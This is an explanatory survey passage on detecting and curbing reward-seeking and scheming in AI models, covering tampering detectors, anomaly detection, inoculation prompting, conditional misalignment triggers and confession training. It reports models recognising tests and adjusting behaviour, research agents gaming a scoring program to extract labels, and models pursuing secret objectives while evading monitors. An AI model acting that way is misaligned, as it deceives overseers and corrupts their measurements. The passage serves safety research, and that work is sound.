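In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested telling those two apart with an honest test, in which developers tell a model what they will reward and then keep their word. He argued that models which want reward for its own sake should respond to such offers, while schemers may not.

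A classic reward-seeker, as Redwood Research describes it, aims for a high reward in the current episode, which is a single attempt at a task. Suppose developers offer a coding agent full marks if it shows them, in a sealed copy of the software, how it would make the tests pass without fixing the fault. A reward-seeker gains by accepting, even if the developers later use what they learn to retrain it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because retraining could remove its long-term aim, and a high score now matters to it only as far as it improves its chances of achieving that aim.

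An honest agent might also accept this offer, since its developers have openly asked for a demonstration. Developers would learn more by offering reward for something the agent has promised a user it won't do. The honest agent should refuse and the reward-seeker should accept. A schemer might also refuse, to look honest, so a refusal would rule out only a simple reward-seeker.

The test also works only if the model believes the offer. Developers often evaluate models in made-up situations, and a model that knows this may suspect a trick. Developers would need some way to show that an offer is real, such as a record of keeping past offers.

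### Finding tampering from inside a model

Measurement tampering detection examines a model's internal computation instead of its response to an offer or a new belief. Roger and colleagues built the first benchmarks for it in 2023. Like the reporter in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", their detectors depend on the predictor representing any tampering in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

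They created four datasets:

| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Measurements | How all measurements can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and the vault's printed description | The diamond is gone, but every check succeeds |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI in the story misleads the auditor |
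| Text edits | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Programs | Whether a program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | The program passes every test but contains an error |

In one example from the last dataset, a function should add two numbers but just doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

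Each dataset has trusted examples, where the measurements are always right, and untrusted examples, where some may be wrong and the detector's developers don't know which. The diamond data, for instance, contain 5,000 trusted examples, whose programs have at most four lines, and 20,000 untrusted examples. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements falsely indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues used the true outcomes of untrusted examples only to score the detection methods.

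A detector has to give real successes higher scores than fake ones. AUROC measures its performance as the probability that a randomly chosen real success scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. To estimate an upper limit on performance, Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true outcomes, which would not be available in practice.

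### The detection methods

One simple baseline is to fine-tune a language model on trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome. The other is to fine-tune the model on all the data to predict measurements, then use its confidence as the score, because this may be lower when tampering is involved.

All but the last of the more advanced methods below add a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's activations) to this second model. The most direct version trains the probe on trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive. This probe may learn to detect whether every check succeeds instead of whether the diamond is there.

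Probing for evidence of tampering uses the cases where tampering was incomplete. If the vault's hardness check succeeds and its shine check fails, something has probably interfered with them. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree.
2. Train a probe to distinguish them from the trusted examples, which contain no tampering.
3. Apply the probe to the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that resemble the inconsistent ones as suspect.

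This method uses evidence from the valley between the two humps to recognise policies on the far side. It works only if successful and failed tampering have something in common inside the model. A capable agent may also produce very few inconsistent examples. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could supply some, since corrupting one measurement is easier than corrupting them all.

The "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted data, real and fake. Both kinds differ from the trusted examples, but the fake ones may differ more, so the probe may classify them as untrusted with higher confidence.

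Probing after concept erasure first removes information about the measurements. It finds the average activations for untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, and the average for the rest. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d, scaled to length 1. For each example's activations z, the method then computes

z − (z · d)d,

which removes the part of z that lies along d. A probe trained on the trusted examples after this step has less opportunity to learn "every check succeeds", and may find the diamond instead.

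Exclusion fine-tuning changes the whole network. The model learns to predict each measurement on all the data. It also learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but this second task leaves out untrusted examples with all-positive measurements. Those are the examples where real and fake successes would get the same label. Roger and colleagues hoped that the second prediction would then depend on the diamond and not on clues about tampering.

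### How well the detectors worked

On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap inconsistently. They write in their results section that no method came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in their discussion they write that the best methods almost matched it.

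On the stories, no method came close to the nearly perfect ceiling. Probing for evidence of tampering did best, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes trained only on trusted stories fit that data but generalised in the wrong direction. They scored well below 0.5, which means they rated fake successes above real ones.

For the text edits, probing for evidence of tampering again beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling, and for the programs, nothing beat the baselines. The models also predicted individual measurements less well in these two datasets, scoring 0.84 and 0.77 compared with 0.92 for the stories. A model that can't predict a program's test results may not represent whether the program is correct, in which case a probe can't detect it.

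The best method also needs disagreement between checks to be evidence of tampering, and in the two weaker datasets it isn't. A program with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others. The vault's checks, however, should agree unless something has interfered with them.

Even in the favourable case, the probe for evidence of tampering broke down when Roger and colleagues added a sentence to each story about whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe had probably learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering rather than whether it had happened. Some versions that trained the entire model for this task, instead of adding a probe, still scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

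The examples in all four datasets were fixed in advance. No agent had learned to tamper to earn reward or had any incentive to avoid the detectors. Training against a detector can change the behaviour it is meant to detect, as Taufeeque and colleagues found with a deception detector. These scores may therefore be too optimistic for a detector that developers use in training.

### Did the result come about in the usual way?

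Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, is a way to check whether the computation behind a good result resembles the computation behind good results that people trust. It does not require a definition of tampering.

In a trusted vault example, all three checks succeed because the diamond is there. Suppose someone understands how the predictor works only on examples like this. If they saw how it calculated the first measurement, they could guess that the other two would also be positive. In a fake success, all three checks also succeed, but one may do so because of a rock and another because somebody replaced the vault's code. The same person would find the first calculation strange and have no basis for predicting the other measurements.

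Practical versions use statistics instead of such an explanation. They record a network's activations on trusted examples and flag new examples whose activations are unusual. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of activations for the new example, μ is the average over trusted examples, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. For a single number, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If trusted examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gets a score of 3. With many numbers, an unusual combination can get a high score even if each number is ordinary.

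*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on models with two ways of answering questions. The models tried to answer correctly when a prompt contained Alice or a similar name, and used a method that was sometimes wrong when it contained Bob or a similar name. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and then had to separate the two ways of answering on hard questions.

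EleutherAI, the group behind this research, had earlier reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector. But every normal prompt in the original data used the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name had changed. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. With one exception, this made detection as hard or harder on every set of questions they compared.

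| Detector | Average AUROC, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from trusted activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, which checks how isolated an example is | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy score, which also uses unlabelled test examples | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Results varied widely around these averages. On arithmetic, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the model and the operation. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on population questions, whereas in some other cases it had not, so there was little to detect. Combining detectors may not help much, because most of those that read activations succeeded and failed on the same questions. A probe trained to recognise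 common misconceptions scored only 0.64 on Mistral.

A detector with a fairly high average AUROC can still miss most anomalies. Suppose the scores for normal and anomalous examples follow two bell curves of equal width, and developers accept false alarms on 5% of normal examples. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 then catches about 67% of the anomalies, while one with 0.74 catches about 23%. If 100 of 10,000 apparently good repairs are fake, the weaker detector flags about 518 repairs, of which only about 23 are fake.

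These models used faulty rules of thumb and did not try to deceive anyone, so the results are indirect evidence about tampering. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and benchmarks.

The method also treats whatever computation produced the trusted examples as normal. If a coding agent made its trusted repairs to please the grader, that motive is part of the normal computation. A detector might still flag the agent when it starts to edit tests, because that is a new way of getting the same result. But it would not flag the motive, and it could raise false alarms about an honest agent that finds an unfamiliar way to fix a fault.

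### When models suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Its behaviour would count as evidence against reward-seeking, even though its reasoning was reward-seeking. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also recognised that a contrast between grader and users was a test, and wrote its code in the users' style.

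A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a strong reward-seeker has a grader gap of 80 points when it suspects nothing, and a gap of −80 when it suspects a test and sides with users to look good. If it is suspicious in a share s of cases, the measured gap is

80(1 − 2s).

The gap is 40 points at s = 25% and zero at s = 50%. If later versions of a model are more suspicious, the measured gap can therefore shrink even though reward-seeking stays the same or grows.

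Fine-tuning on documents was meant to avoid this problem, and Højmark and colleagues found no clear case in their experiments of a model doubting the beliefs it had learned that way. They are unsure whether this will last. A more capable model might notice that somebody has changed its beliefs and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal.

Evidence from inside a model depends less on what the model reveals in its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training,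 which is evidence that the model was using the representation rather than only storing it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can still mislead a detector that reads its activations. Trusted examples often come from simple, closely watched tasks, which the model may represent as tests. The detector could then learn to separate situations the model represents as tests from those it doesn't, just as the earlier detectors could succeed by detecting the name Alice. It would flag honest work in ordinary use as unusual, and it might miss tampering in any task the model represents as a test.

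## Training methods meant to favour good behaviour

If tests show that a model has learned to please its graders, developers still need a way to train a better one. Correcting every flaw in the measurements would remove the incentive to exploit those flaws. Where that is impossible, developers can try to change the inductive bias to favour the intended policy. Some methods only teach a model to behave well in certain situations, as safety training on chats did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

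These methods matter most for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers need known answers to tell whether a method worked. They usually keep those answers out of training and use them only for scoring.

### Testing honesty on a new kind of question

Christiano proposed an experiment of this sort in 2021. It starts with a language model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen few translations. The people who train it know only English. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check its answers about the meaning and grammar of a French sentence, but not about tone, such as whether the speaker is angry or sad. They train it on the questions they can check and then ask it about tone, and bilingual speakers mark those answers.

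The model has presumably learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experiment therefore tests whether its tendency to report what it has learned carries over to a new subject. Christiano wanted three to five kinds of question instead of a thousand, because he expected developers to face only a few real jumps from questions people can check to questions they can't.

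He guessed that this simple version would fail, and suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. An English speaker who asks how the author feels can reject "'en colère' means 'angry'" because it doesn't answer the question. People can also compare the model's answers about the same phrase in several sentences. A model that passes these checks either tells the truth about tone or invents convincing answers. Because it already has to tell the truth about grammar and meaning, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn.

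One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Rewarding plausible answers usually produces answers that are plausible and sometimes wrong, and the commenter thought that anything from complete honesty to frequent inaccuracy could pass the checks. Christiano replied that staying coherent under any amount of questioning takes a lot of work, and that strict enough checks might leave only a few isolated policies. They disagreed about whether honesty and skilled invention form two separate humps or are joined by a continuous range of policies.

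Another commenter warned that the result might be hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only to be plausible about tone does so 17% of the time. The second model may be less honest, or it may just have had less help learning what people mean by "tone". Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result.

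He also worried that a positive result might come from imitation. Human writing contains many honest explanations of French and few skilled fabrications about it, so a model might answer honestly by copying that writing, then stop being honest on matters no human understands. A program that plays the video game StarCraft and explains its moves, without having read anything about the game, would be a harder test. He doubted that models like GPT-3 had yet learned to tell people what they want to hear, so their honesty would be weak evidence about models that had.

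### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a similar problem on a larger scale in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replacing the human judge with a weak model. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the large model on correct answers to get a ceiling for its performance.

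Their central measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, since (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

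| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Effect of additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, and above 40% for some pairs closer in size | A chain of models of increasing size helped |
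| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | A chain of models did not help |

The confidence method rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. This shifts the inductive bias towards what the student already believes, which helps if those beliefs are better than the teacher's. In the chain of models, each model labels data for the next, much like Christiano's short hops. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

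The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language questions, the largest students often improved at first, then got worse as they fitted the teachers' labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. This fits the earlier calculation in bits, where each additional predictable error strengthens a policy that predicts the labeller. Encouragingly, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

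That trend may not continue when people are the teachers. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will probably represent human behaviour well, whereas their student models may have had no similar help in imitating a small network. A human simulator may therefore be easier to learn than a simulator of the small network was in this experiment. The students' pretraining data also included human-level answers to similar questions, but no such text exists for knowledge that people lack.

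By 2026, AI agents were doing some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. When the team tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

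The agents also gamed the scoring. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither teacher nor student. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. The 97% is therefore partly a result of repeated attempts on the same test questions, although the best method also succeeded on other subjects, which shows that it was more general. Such a score can also be calculated only when somebody has the right answers, so a developer who needs a strong model's judgement on a question that people can't settle can't measure it this way.

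### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting changes the request during training but keeps the flawed scoring. Suppose a coding agent earns reward for hard-coding the answer to a test. If the user asked for a working program, rewarding this solution teaches the agent to disregard the user. But if the prompt asked for code that only needs to pass that test, the agent is following instructions. Developers train with this prompt and remove it when they deploy the model.

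Two groups tested the idea separately in 2025 and then agreed to call it inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the small open model Qwen 2 7B entirely on hard-coded solutions. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later hacked less on ordinary requests than a model trained without those prompts. With two of the four prompts, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because the hacked solutions still taught it to write Python and follow instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to use another programming language, worked much less well.

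In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered English questions in English.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the training data more probable under the model. Suppose a model would hard-code an answer 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time after a prompt that asks for it. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the push towards hard-coding falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the method also worked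 with Qwen 2, where none of the prompts produced any hacking before training. Either the prompts made hacking more likely, but not likely enough to appear, or the explanation is incomplete.

Each predictable grading error counted 6.6 bits against the intended policy, which gave the faulty label a low probability. Once the prompt asks for the cheat, cheating is as likely under an instruction-following policy as under a reward-seeking one, so the error favours neither. Inoculation therefore removes evidence for the reward-seeking policy without adding evidence for the instruction-following one, and the choice between them depends on the inductive bias.

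Inoculation only works for cheating that developers can describe in advance. The prompt's wording can also matter a great deal. To prevent flattery about mathematics, Wichers and colleagues told a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt far less effective. Early results also suggested that the protection may weaken over longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

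Both groups trained their models on finished examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, and inoculation substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour in their study too. It therefore greatly weakened the link between cheating and a dishonest persona, even though training still rewarded the cheating.

### When the old behaviour comes back

A model that behaves well without the training prompt may have learned to misbehave only when that prompt is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues looked for this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by adding cues from training to their tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, using the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when its instructions called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the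 original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, 90 of the training answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, for instance by naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual format. When later questions asked for that format, models trained without an inoculation prompt gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine out of ten runs. Restoring the prompt after training brought the rate close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. The size of this problem depends on the prompt's wording, since with a different inoculation prompt the persona returned only after instructions very close to the one used in training.

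Ordinary safety training can leave the same kind of trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in training. When the model was trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations, the rate with the Python string request fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

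These results may overstate the danger for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts are the training data. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on them with the inoculation prompt in place. When the prompt was restored after training, 11.6% of the model's answers on other subjects were harmful, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Milder and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. The improvement also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

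Further training might stop the inoculation prompt from triggering bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that starts with an inoculated model, records its good answers to ordinary prompts, and trains it to give the same answers when the inoculation prompt is present. This training targets only that prompt, so developers would still have to find the other phrases that trigger the old behaviour.

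Another possibility is to use a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a word for a quarantine mode in which AI systems are allowed to misbehave for research. Before fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model, they trained it on documents that explained this mode and said the systems behaved well outside it. They then trained it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with prompts that placed it in the quarantine mode, and tested it without the word.

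The model gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model with documents also kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. However, prompts similar to those used in the harmful training still increased misbehaviour, even without the invented word. The method also did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A plain inoculation prompt did better on dangerous advice and about as well on the broader tests.

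In all these experiments, people or other models could recognise the bad behaviour. Developers who inoculate against cheating they can't detect could not directly confirm that it had stopped, and would have to guess which prompts might bring it back.

### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-conditioned training* goes further and tells the model how its evaluator is flawed. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who will score the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, hope that a model trained this way will learn how answers depend on the evaluator and apply this to an evaluator better than any it encountered in training. The method tries to make use of the link between rewarded cheating and later behaviour, which inoculation tries to break.

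In their simpler experiment, a user claims an answer to an addition problem and the model says whether the claim is correct. The evaluator's suggestibility, s, determines the reward for agreeing:

| User's claim | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1, or s if that is higher | 0 |
| False | s | 1 |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility, s, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values are spread evenly, agreeing with a false claim earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that knows nothing about the evaluator therefore has no incentive to be honest about false claims. A model that knows s earns more by agreeing only when s is above 1. When the model was used, the prompt gave s as 0%, lower than any value in training.

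With these descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 21.6% of false claims on average, compared with 47.9% after training without them. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit. In three of the nine runs, training did not overcome the original model's tendency to agree. The experiment was fairly favourable to the method, because honest answers already received higher rewards in the training cases where s was below 1, so the model had to continue a trend it had seen.

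The other experiment was harder in this respect because every training answer was politically biased. Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four political positions, two progressive and two conservative, and named the position in the prompt. When they then told the model that the evaluator was unbiased, it gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same responses without the position named.

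The original Llama model, given the same instruction but no biased training, scored 82.0%, though it refused more often. On this measure, the labels reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the biased training. The grading model was related to the one that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the result only as a sign of the direction of the effect. They have not compared the method with inoculation.

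Evaluation-conditioned training responds to the human simulator problem by describing to the model an ideal evaluator who knows everything and makes no mistakes. Such an evaluator accepts only true answers, so even a model that only predicts what this evaluator will accept would have to give true answers. However, the model may not answer according to that description. It has never earned a reward from an ideal evaluator, and it may have information that ordinary people will read its answer. A policy that answers for the described evaluator and one that answers for the actual evaluator can earn the same rewards throughout training, which is the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem.

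Developers also need to know their evaluators' flaws well enough to describe them. In both experiments, the researchers created the flaw themselves and could measure whether the model overcame it. Developers would mislabel a grader whose blind spot they didn't know about, and the model could learn that careful evaluators have that blind spot too.

### Admitting mistakes and hidden aims

A model that sometimes cheats would be easier to oversee if it admitted this when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to teach this with 385 simple quiz questions they wrote. Each question appeared in two short conversations, once with a right answer from the model and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make occasional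 mistakes and to admit them.

The tests were very different. In four longer tasks, the prompt gave the model a hidden objective alongside the user's task, with instructions to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, and also questioned models that had none.

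They measured the result with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that are true and R is the share of hidden objectives the model admits to. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one, so its score was 0. The trained model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of its objectives, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story reduced this in only one of the four tasks.

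After self-report training, the model still carried out its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. The training therefore changed neither the incentive to misbehave nor the misbehaviour, but it gave overseers a way to find out about it. It is less clear that this would work for aims a model acquires in training. The hidden objectives here were written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat them. A tendency to please graders may not be written there, and the model might not be able to describe it even if it were willing.

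An Anthropic researcher who worked on a similar study and corresponded with Li's team has questioned what the quiz training teaches. The researcher says the benefit almost disappears if the model trains only on the honest replies and not on the wrong answers before them. The original model already admitted its quiz mistakes every time, so there was no dishonesty to correct. The Anthropic study trained models to be honest where they would otherwise have lied, and this partly carried over to five new settings, where their average honesty rose from 27% to 52%. In three of those settings, the models had previously learned to lie about a particular subject.

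OpenAI's confessions method, from December 2025, is meant to keep the incentive that produced the cheating from affecting the model's report of it. After its main answer, the model writes a confession about any way it fell short, and another model scores the confession. Suppose cheating earns 1 point and an honest failure earns 0. If a single score covers both the answer and the confession, the model could lose its point by admitting that it cheated. If the confession is scored separately, the model can keep the point and earn more by admitting what it did.

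This removes the incentive to hide cheating only as far as the judge can recognise an honest confession. If the judge can't tell that the model edited a log, it may give a confident denial full marks. Confessing truthfully has one advantage, since the model can tell the judge where to look. But a model that has learned what the judge can verify could confess only to that and leave out the edited log. The same systematic errors that reward cheating in the main answer could then reward incomplete confessions.

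OpenAI's results do not yet settle whether training makes confessions more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed well before the training, and somewhat better after it. The team found no deliberate omissions in the failed confessions it examined from before or after training. The improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty, though thorough reports are also useful.

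Separating the report from the answer did not help in Anthropic's study. The researchers gave their model a section for honest statements and never rewarded lies there, but it lied in that section about the same things as in its answers. Training the whole model to be honest worked at least as well. The Anthropic researcher still thought a separate section could work, and wanted to see confession training tested on models that would otherwise lie in their confessions. One of OpenAI's researchers was more interested in adding confessions to many more training environments to see whether the benefit grows.
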